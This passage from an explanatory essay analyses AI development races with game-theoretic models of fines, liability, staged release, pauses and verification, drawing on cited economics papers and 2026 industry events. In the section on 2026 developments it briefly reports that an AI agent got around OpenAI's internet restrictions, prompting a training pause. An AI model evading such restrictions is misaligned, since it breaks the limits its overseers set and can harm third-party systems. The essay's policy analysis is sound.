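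By the regulator's measure, this scores −4.44, slightly worse than the −4.34 from a fine of 0.5. The measure leaves out society's loss when careful work delays the benefits of AI, so making everyone careful all the time scores better. If that loss exceeded 0.2 in the easy case, the lower fine would be better. But the regulator would have to set it accurately, because the fine has this effect only between 0.4 and 0.465.

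Developers also reveal that alignment is easy when they pay the fine. But they choose Safe in both the middle and the hard case, so the regulator cannot tell from their choices when to ban.

### When developers disagree

Suppose nobody knows the true difficulty and the two developers disagree about it. The first assigns probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% to the easy, middle and hard cases, so it puts the risk from Fast at about 5%. The second assigns them 10%, 30% and 60%, and puts the risk at about 61%. With an expected fine of 0.3, the pessimistic developer chooses Safe whatever its rival does, because any expected fine above 0.193 is enough to deter it from Fast. The optimistic developer still chooses Fast, because deterring it when its rival chooses Safe would take an expected fine of 0.421.

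The optimist wins the race and releases a system that nobody made safe. Under the regulator's prior, the risk is 25.4%, the same as if both developers had raced, so the pessimist's caution only ensures that the less careful developer wins. A fine that would restrain a developer with average beliefs doesn't help either, because the most optimistic developer would still race.

Adding developers makes this worse. If each developer independently has a one-in-ten chance of being that optimistic, the chance that at least one is that optimistic is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten.

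A large enough fine for choosing Fast deters every developer, whether or not they agree on how hard alignment is. Even a developer certain that alignment is easy gains at most half the prize by choosing Fast, so an expected fine above 0.5 is enough. A penalty charged only after a catastrophe is less reliable, because a developer that thinks alignment is easy does not expect to pay it.

### Limited testing, then a decision on release

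*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines this weakness in a model with one developer, N households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone, to a limited group of testers or to nobody. In the second, it can expand the release or withdraw the system. Each licence does some harm to every household, including those that don't use the system, as when social media algorithms polarise public opinion. Nobody knows how large the harm is, and the developer is at least as optimistic about it as society is.

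A trial on m households produces information about the harm with probability (m/k)^α, where k is the number of households needed to guarantee information. Because α is below 1, the first households raise this probability the most. The trial reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it.

Let v be what a household will pay for the system, which is its usefulness minus any harm the household expects to suffer from its own use. Let h be the harm that one licence does to one household. The developer feels a share χ of that harm, where χ is 1 if it suffers as much as a household and 0 if it does not suffer at all. The developer releases the system to everyone at once if

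v ≥ χ × (the developer's estimate of h)

Society would want an immediate full release only if

v ≥ (N + χ) × (society's estimate of h)

The two conditions differ because the developer ignores the harm to the N households and expects each licence to do less harm. If χ is 0, the developer releases the system to everyone as soon as anyone will pay for it. Even when the developer runs a trial first, it may run a larger one than society would choose, because it ignores most of the harm to the public and is more hopeful about the results.

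Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues first consider a tax on harm that has already occurred, which works like legal liability. This tax makes all of the developer's decisions socially optimal if the developer and society hold the same beliefs, but not if their beliefs differ.

Suppose a licence sells for 10, and the regulator expects each licence to cause 12 in harm to other people while the developer expects 2. Society would want testing first. Under a tax equal to the harm, the developer expects to pay 2 and keep 8, so it releases the system to everyone. Multiplying the tax by six would stop this developer. But a developer that shared the regulator's view would then expect to pay 72 per licence, and it would test on too few people or not at all. The regulator cannot choose the right multiple without knowing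 what the developer believes.

The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. The developer could then no longer hope to avoid payment, but it would still run too large a trial because it overrates the chance of a profitable release. The tax has to rise with the developer's optimism to correct this. If the regulator asks developers what they believe, they will all claim to be pessimists to pay less.

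A regulator that cannot observe developers' beliefs can still set a tax per licence that leads to the right decision in the second period. The tax is zero if the system looks beneficial and takes all of the revenue if the system looks harmful. But in the first period, one tax rate has to apply to every type of developer. The best rate balances the costs and benefits of testing across all of them, so it generally doesn't lead each developer to run a trial of the right size.

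Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule does better. If uncertainty about the harm is low, the regulator allows full release immediately. If it is high, the regulator limits the trial to the number of testers that society would choose, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system for everyone or order the developer to withdraw it. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants to test on at least that many people and tests on exactly the number allowed. The regulator needs only its own estimate of the harm. The rule also works under limited liability, where a developer cannot pay more than it earns. A tax on realised harm fails in that case, even if everyone agrees about the risk.

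The fine of more than 0.5 in the worked game succeeds for the same reason. It is so large that developers' beliefs no longer affect what they do, so it is effectively a prohibition. Guerreiro and colleagues likewise find that a tax can match their two-stage rule if it confiscates a developer's revenue whenever the developer departs from the efficient choice.

The social optimum in this result is the best outcome according to the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is wrong and the developer is right, the rule still produces the outcome that the regulator mistakenly thinks is best. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators about the risks and the two sides do not disagree much.

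How far the result applies to alignment depends mainly on whether a trial is safe. In the model, harm grows with the number of users, and withdrawing the system ends the harm, so a small trial can do only a little damage. If a release cannot be undone, a trial has no value, and the regulator should allow or forbid the system based on what it already believes. This second case would include a system that could cause a catastrophe while a few hundred people were testing it, or before its developer had released it. The model also leaves out rivals that might overtake a developer during its trial.

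Within those limits, developers do sometimes test this way. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider launch. When the researchers first presented their work, many people thought it implausible that a firm would do this.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Besides running trials, society can learn about harm by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ. As the years pass without one, society's belief p that it will ever come falls at the rate λp(1 − p).

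When a disaster strikes, some industries that use the technology cannot go back to the old one. An industry should therefore adopt only if the extra output it would gain now exceeds

p × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster)

where η is the chance of being unable to go back. As p falls, more industries pass this test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

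In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes twenty years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology cannot go back to the old one, and damages run from one to five times an industry's output. The probability that society assigns to the technology being disastrous falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and about 3% after forty. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

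In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. It does more damage if it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay matters relatively little. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefit. Firms left to themselves adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each industry can correct this. A single tax for all industries cannot change the order in which they adopt, so the regulator may do better to bar the most dangerous industries from adopting the technology until a fixed date.

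In this model, the case for waiting assumes that society learns at the same speed however many industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harms appear only when people use the technology, and appear sooner the more widely they use it.

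Suppose that adopting AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that harmful AI also does 4 of damage in each, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If society can't learn from the first period whether AI is harmful, it should adopt only if it thinks the probability of harm is below 25%. If full adoption in the first period would reveal any harm, and society could then stop, it should adopt at any probability up to about 39%. Between 25% and 39%, it should expect a loss in the first period, but the expected benefit of continuing if AI proves harmless outweighs that loss.

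The table gives Gans's first-period results relative to those for a society that cannot learn. An optimist is a society that would adopt AI given its current beliefs, and a pessimist is one that would not.

| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and some pessimists adopt faster |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists do not change |

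Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyber threats, which society has some chance of correcting. An AI catastrophe belongs in the right-hand column. In that case, learning never gives an optimist a reason to move faster, and it gives a pessimist one only if the evidence comes from using AI.

Years without trouble are also less reassuring in the case of alignment, because they are evidence of safety only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused trouble by now. If λ were 1% a year instead of 5%, twenty such years would lower the estimated probability of disaster only from 20% to 17%. And if a hard problem can look easy at first, as Anthropic warned, years of safe experience with weaker systems are little evidence that stronger ones are safe. Waiting then helps only if researchers use the time to find better evidence.

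### Does more information always help?

A regulator acting alone can never lose by learning something, because it can always ignore what it has learned. This is no longer guaranteed when several players learn at once and respond to each other. In the worked game with an expected fine of 0.38, developers that know only the prior choose Safe whatever their rival does, and the risk is 20.2%. If they learn the difficulty, they choose Fast in the easy case and Safe in the hard case. In the middle case they are in a Stag Hunt, which may end with both choosing Fast. The fine led developers to choose Safe in every case because they did not know which case they were in, so telling them can raise the overall risk to as much as 25.2%.

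Information about rivals can do harm too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its system is safe with probability s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters much more to winning than reducing safety does.

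Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. It also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety if it exceeds 1.

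If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks, because they have no chance of winning otherwise. If all capabilities are public, a leader with a margin of Δ over the second team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore cuts safety almost to nothing when the second team is close behind.

Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives the following chances of disaster.

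| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest state. Otherwise, letting teams know their rivals' capabilities increases the danger when enmity is high and capability matters a lot, but can reduce it when both are low.

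The uncertainty in this model is about capability, not alignment difficulty. Every team knows exactly how much risk remains at a given level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues liken a team's ignorance of its own capability to the position of real AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build, which is a separate question from how hard it is to align. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about publishing who is ahead, but not a reason to keep developers ignorant of alignment difficulty.

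Even that caution depends on how the race works. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so that a lead raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They set the amount of luck with a number they call decisiveness, and the higher this number, the less luck matters. If two states differ by 0.5 in performance, the leader wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99% when it is 10.

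Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut safety drastically when they discover a narrow one. The first effect is stronger when luck matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe how fear of an unseen rival drove the Manhattan Project, and cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

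There is some evidence that people respond to their position in a race as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development over at least five rounds. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player ahead faster, but they raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players who fell behind turned to Unsafe. But the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone.

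Knowing what a rival is doing has a different effect from knowing how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that can each permanently stop development. The risk comes from pushing the frontier further. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither pushes the technology beyond a definite limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium.

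Partial improvements in transparency can still backfire. When the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, faster detection means each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. This can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately, and only much faster detection restores it. Secrecy about capabilities may also make restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that pace themselves against a safety threshold, rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a deployment lag. A firm that learns of a rival's progress only when the product appears cannot match the rival's restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the result as hidden capabilities making pacing harder to sustain.

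## Would developers stop on their own if the danger were high?

In every version of the worked game so far, somebody builds the system and developers choose only how carefully to build it. A frightened developer could also stay out of the race. If fear alone kept both developers out in the hard case, a ban would cost money without preventing anything.

### Adding the choice to stay out

Suppose that each developer can stay out, and that both get 0 if neither builds. The forum post that denies the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, published in August 2026, works out when such a pause would last. Let W be the value of winning, |D| the size of the loss from a catastrophe, and q the probability that the winner's system causes one. A developer that builds while its rival stays out is sure to win, so it expects

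(1 − q) × W − q × |D|

Building alone is worse than a mutual pause when this is below 0, which means

q > W / (W + |D|)

The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Below the threshold, each developer builds regardless of what its rival does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above it, the game is a Stag Hunt. Racing is still an equilibrium there, because a developer whose rival is building can't prevent the catastrophe by staying out and only gives up its own chance of winning.

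The threshold does not depend on the cost of losing to a rival. Fear of losing can keep a race going, but it gives neither side a reason to break a pause that both trust, since nobody wins during a pause. This limits the common argument that the United States cannot stop because a Chinese victory would be so bad.

According to the post, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. On those estimates, a pause is an equilibrium for anyone who thinks doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. One commenter doubted that powerful people think doom is that much worse. Building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would greatly raise W.

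In the worked game, winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs each developer 2, so the threshold is one third.

| What happens | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds alone and chooses Safe | 0.85 | −1.73 |
| A developer builds alone and chooses Fast | 0.4 | −1.76 |
| Both stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Both build and choose Fast | 0 | −1.80 |
| A developer stays out while its rival chooses Fast | −0.4 | −1.84 |

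In the middle case, the risk is 5% or 20%, both well below a third, so developers build. In the hard case, a developer loses at least 1.73 by building alone. But if its rival is already racing, staying out leaves it another 0.04 worse off. Each developer therefore stays out only if it expects the other to stay out too.

### How much trust a pause needs

In the hard case, staying out lowers a developer's payoff by 0.04 if its rival builds and raises it by 1.76 if its rival also stays out. The developer should therefore stay out if it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that its rival will too.

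That figure rises steeply as the danger falls towards the threshold. In the table, the prize and the loss from a catastrophe are the same as before, and care is assumed not to affect the risk. The right-hand column adds a penalty for losing to a rival whose system is safe.

| Risk of catastrophe | Confidence needed if losing safely is worth 0 | Confidence needed if losing safely is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
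| 35% | 87% | 93% |
| 40% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 70% | 12% | 21% |
| 92% | 2% | 4% |

Fear of losing does not change the threshold, but it raises how much developers must trust each other before they pause. Just above the threshold, each must be almost certain that the others will pause too.

The regulator can't rely on restraint even when little trust is needed. In the hard case, society gets −5 if both developers stay out on their own and −18.4 if they race. A ban lowers society's payoff by 0.3 because it has to be enforced, and that 0.3 is wasted if the developers would have stayed out anyway. The ban is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a race without it is more than about 2%.

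A ban is better for society than the safety rule once the risk that remains after careful work passes 25%. But even developers who trust each other completely would keep building until that risk reaches 33%, because most of the harm falls on other people.

These results depend on what developers believe. Under the prior from the previous section, the average risk is 25.4% from Fast and 20.2% from Safe. Both are below a third, so developers who hold that prior build, despite a one-in-five chance that they are in the hard case. When the two developers disagree, only the pessimist puts the risk above a third. It would have joined a pause, but because its optimistic rival is building, it gains by racing too.

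The Manhattan Project is a rare case of people setting a threshold in advance. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that some of its physicists feared an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not proceed if the chance was more than about three in a million. By the formula above, he was treating the end of the world as over 300,000 times as bad as winning was good. The calculated chance was slightly below his threshold, and the work continued. The threshold was extremely cautious, but it was only useful if the estimate was sound. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real doubt was whether the physicists had the right model at all, and suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate. An early hydrogen bomb later produced two and a half times its predicted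 yield because its designers had misjudged one of the fuel's ingredients.

### A race to deploy first

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a greater danger does not deter developers at all. Tan models two players close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is aligned with probability π, and if it isn't, each player loses D. The player who deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

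Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to go first once the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs contain the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Players therefore prefer to lead whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), no matter how large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

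Suppose that deployment costs 1, the system has a 50% chance of being aligned, each player loses 10 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes the whole prize, V. Each player prefers leading to following once V passes 2, but leading has a positive expected payoff only once V passes 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If V is 6, the leader expects −3 and the follower expects −5, so both try to lead even though each expects a loss. If each player lost 100 in a catastrophe instead of 10, the region would extend from 2 to 102.

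Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows everyone how bad things could get, would not slow the race by itself, and could even speed it up if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. In the example, a player that thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 40% chance gains an extra 10 × 0.1, or 1, by going first. This gain covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would go first for any prize above zero.

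Tan and the forum post disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens if a player waits. Tan compares leading with following, which assumes that somebody will deploy. If both players could hold back and get 0, a player facing a V of 6 would compare −3 with 0 and hold back as long as its rival did. The suicide region would then be a Stag Hunt. If deployment is free and the winner takes everything, the top of Tan's region is the forum post's threshold, V / (V + D), and leading has a positive payoff only if the chance of misalignment is below it.

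Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much the result depends on this assumption. A country that does not launch a first strike survives if its enemy is also deterred, so waiting is worth about 0. D then no longer cancels, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. For AGI, Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will keep accelerating whatever the other player does. This may describe the final weeks of a race between secretive rivals, but it is harder to accept for a race that lasts years, in which each side can watch and respond to the other. Although the game is set in continuous time, Tan derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to future research.

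Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can change speed at any moment, and show what happens when waiting does have value. In one of their examples, at an intermediate level of risk, a leader that holds back against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once. At a higher level of risk, holding back for a short time leaves the leader better off even against that rival, so racing is not an equilibrium in their high-risk region. In their model, the danger comes from the more advanced firm, so the leader can remove it for a while by slowing down alone. Tan's players cannot do this, because the rival's system is ready too.

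### When restraint means going slower

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that both kinds of game can arise. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

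A country whose rival stays at baseline changes its payoff by this much if it accelerates:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c

If the result is positive, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if it is negative, the game is a Stag Hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, a country that accelerates alone gains 2 before subtracting c. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma if c is 1 and a Stag Hunt if c is 3. If the rival is already accelerating, the country bears c whatever it does, so c cancels, as D does in Tan's model, and the country accelerates.

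Neither country can prevent AGI in this model, so restraint means going slower. That makes c the harm that acceleration adds, which can be small even when AGI is extremely dangerous. In the worked game's hard case, for example, Fast adds only one percentage point to the 91% risk that comes with Safe, so the choice between Safe and Fast is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the same payoffs, the choice between building and staying out is a Stag Hunt. Part of the dispute over which game describes the AI race is about which choices developers have.

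Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Suppose they agree to stay at baseline, and each will accelerate permanently if the other cheats. If the returns they earn along the way do not depend on speed, the agreement holds when

c > (chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

With a 10% chance per round, c in the example has to exceed only 0.2 instead of 2, because a country that cheats gets only one round's head start before its rival responds. But cheating becomes tempting again if a country earns much more along the way by accelerating alone. The threat of a response also works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

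A third possibility is that both players prefer mutual racing, so neither wants an agreement. Game theorists call this Deadlock. A single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has this structure, since each player gets 2 if both choose Unsafe and 1 if both choose Safe. Over a whole race, however, the risk of a setback accumulates, and mutual Safe play brings the higher total payoff once the maximum risk passes about 13%.

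### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race. Racing raises a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk. A safe win is worth 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1.

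The result depends on how much of the prize the winner withholds from the loser and on σ, which measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Putting numbers into the formulas for two equally capable states gives these thresholds for C.

| Winner's advantage | σ | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
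| Winner takes all | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 70% of that | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In each row, the states race below the lower threshold, are in a Stag Hunt between the two thresholds, and pause above the higher one without needing to trust each other. Greater uncertainty helps because a state can no longer be confident that cutting corners will win the race.

The outcome can be worse when the states are unequal. Suppose one state has a lead large enough to win 95% of the time if both make the same choice. With σ at 0.1 and the winner taking all, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. If C is below about 3.9, the trailing state races, since cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

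These thresholds are much lower than the forum post's formula would suggest. At a 15% risk, that formula makes a pause stable only if a catastrophe is more than 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The thresholds differ because a state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can still win the race safely. Their pause amounts to slower, perfectly safe development, which is close to the middle case, where careful work usually succeeds. In the hard case, a temporary pause would leave most of the danger in place, and neither state could expect a safe win afterwards.

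Roussel and colleagues argue that governments may be moving towards the thresholds, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. None of this measures any government's estimate of C. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their essay for general readers, accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain from racing, and that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause even if it became rational. A reader of the essay objected that China mainly wants to spread cheap models through its industry, so the race is largely an American idea. Abraham and colleagues mention some evidence for a similar difference between the two countries. If the difference is real, a model with two identical racers exaggerates how hard restraint would be.

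### The most reckless developer sets the level

In Polborn's model, any number of developers choose how much freedom to give their AI systems. More freedom makes a system stronger against its competitors, but if any developer exceeds an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the developer that allows the most freedom. A developer that allows less makes its own system weaker without reducing the risk, so in equilibrium all developers allow the same amount.

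How much restraint developers can sustain depends on the one that values winning most, since it has the strongest reason to loosen its limits. It is always an equilibrium for no developer to show restraint. A cautious majority can't get more restraint from the others by setting an example, much as the pessimist in the worked game could not restrain the optimist.

Suppose a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the risk rises in proportion to the freedom developers give their systems. Polborn's formula then gives the risk in the safest equilibrium.

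| Number of developers | If strength matters moderately to winning (α = 3) | If it matters greatly (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

With two developers and a 42% risk, each has an expected payoff of −0.39. Each would get close to 0.05 if both restrained their systems almost completely, but they can't sustain that restraint because each would gain by loosening its limits slightly.

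In Polborn's model, a lone developer would take no risk, so competition creates the danger. But the risk is highest with two developers and falls as more join, as long as no developer values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. It falls because a developer gains less from a slightly stronger system when there are many competitors, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the developer that causes it. In the earlier worked game, by contrast, more rivals made restraint harder, because a single Fast developer was sure to beat any number of Safe ones.

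### What a regulator can add

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a rule has to change the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues' condition shows three ways to do this. The regulator could put a greater burden on the country or company that accelerates, reduce the head start that acceleration brings, or narrow the gap between A and B by sharing the benefits.

Tan calculates how large such changes would have to be. In the example above, the best outcome for the two players together is to deploy when V reaches 22, a threshold that counts both players' losses. Guaranteeing the follower about 45% of the prize would raise the value of V at which players rush to deploy from 2 to 22. So would a liability of 20 that falls only on the leader, because a loss the follower doesn't share no longer cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the loss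 from global ruin, and regards liability as more useful for disasters that people would survive.

In a Stag Hunt, the regulator mainly has to supply evidence that rivals have stopped. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that AI chips could help to verify. If winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and an uncoordinated race has at least a 10% chance of ending in doom, a party gains by cheating only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning the race it would start. This threshold is 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), assuming that losing is no better than doom. Inspections that catch cheating early reduce the cheater's chance of winning, which makes the agreement easier to keep.

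But verification gets harder over time. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but fewer than six after 24 months of full compliance. The parties can sustain a planned 36-month pause only until a review at about month 19, or month 25 if they use the time for safety research.

Tan also warns that good monitoring can backfire near the end of a race. The leader has time to be careful when monitoring shows that a rival is years from deployment. But a player that is behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything once it learns that its rival is nearly ready, so Tan would combine verification with a guaranteed share of the prize.

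A regulator would probably need both evidence and penalties, because developers with different beliefs can be playing different games. The pessimist in the worked game would stop if an inspector reported that its rival had stopped. The optimist would see the same report as an opportunity, and only a penalty or a physical barrier would stop it from continuing.

### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Most of the models predict this choice for a company that expects its rivals to continue. The decision doesn't show which game Anthropic is in, because racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both a Prisoner's Dilemma and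 a Stag Hunt.

OpenAI slowed down without waiting for anyone else to act. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused more training after an agent got around its internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026), and it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

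Unilateral restraint fits Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk region, in which a leader gains by slowing down alone. But a simpler explanation is that a company faces lawsuits, angry customers and attention from regulators if its agents break into other people's systems. Its rivals don't share these consequences, so they don't cancel out as a global catastrophe does in Tan's model. The pauses also covered particular kinds of work, and OpenAI remained in the race throughout.

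Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

A company in a Stag Hunt would call for a common rule to reassure its rivals. A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma could support the rule just as sincerely while intending to race until it took effect. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. Companies with any of these three motives would make the same public statement.

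A company that had good evidence its rivals had stopped, and that could resume its own work unseen, would resume in a Prisoner's Dilemma but not in a Stag Hunt. No company was in that position in 2026, because none had a verified promise from its rivals to stop.

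## When do penalties make developers safer?

In the worked game, a large enough fine for choosing Fast makes every developer careful. That result assumes each developer calculates its best reply to the fine and to its rivals. Companies may not know enough to do that, and may instead imitate whoever seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory studies which behavior spreads when companies imitate each other in this way.

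### Copying what pays

According to Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, John Maynard Smith and George Price founded evolutionary game theory in 1973 with a study of contests between animals. Animals inherit their way of fighting, and those that fight more successfully leave more offspring, so their way of fighting becomes more common. In models of companies, strategies spread by imitation instead. How well a strategy does depends on what everyone else is doing. For example, a careless company may do very well among careful rivals but badly among careless ones.

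In the AI models, a developer compares its payoff with that of another developer and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is how much better the other is doing and β is how strongly payoffs guide imitation. If β × gap is 0, the chance of copying is 50%. If it is 2, the chance is 88%. Now and then a developer tries a strategy at random, so the population never gets stuck for good. The models calculate how much of the time the population spends on each strategy.

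### A race in which the careless risk their own money

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. A race takes W steps. A Safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost c for its precautions. A Fast developer pays nothing and completes s steps per round (s > 1). In every round, the two share market earnings of b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which is split if they tie.

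A developer loses everything it has earned with probability p if it is always Fast, p/2 if it is Fast half the time, and zero if it is always Safe.

The model measures payoffs per round, so a developer that finishes sooner does better even if the prize is the same. If the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, we can ignore b and c, which leaves these payoffs:

| Developer's strategy | Against a Safe rival | Against a Fast rival |
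|---|---|---|
| Safe | B / 2W | 0 |
| Fast | (1 − p) × sB / W | (1 − p) × sB / 2W |

Two Safe developers do better than two Fast ones if B / 2W is greater than (1 − p) × sB / 2W. Dividing both sides by B / 2W gives

p > 1 − 1/s

Whether safety spreads is a separate matter. In a large population, the strategy that earns more in an even mix of the two is the likelier to take over. In such a mix, a developer meets each kind of rival equally often, so we can add up each row of the table. Safe comes out ahead if B / 2W is greater than (1 − p) × 3sB / 2W, which means

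p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If Fast developers work 1.5 times as quickly as Safe ones, the thresholds are 33% and 78%, as Han and colleagues report. Including the earnings and costs from their main example changes the thresholds to about 34% and just under 78%.

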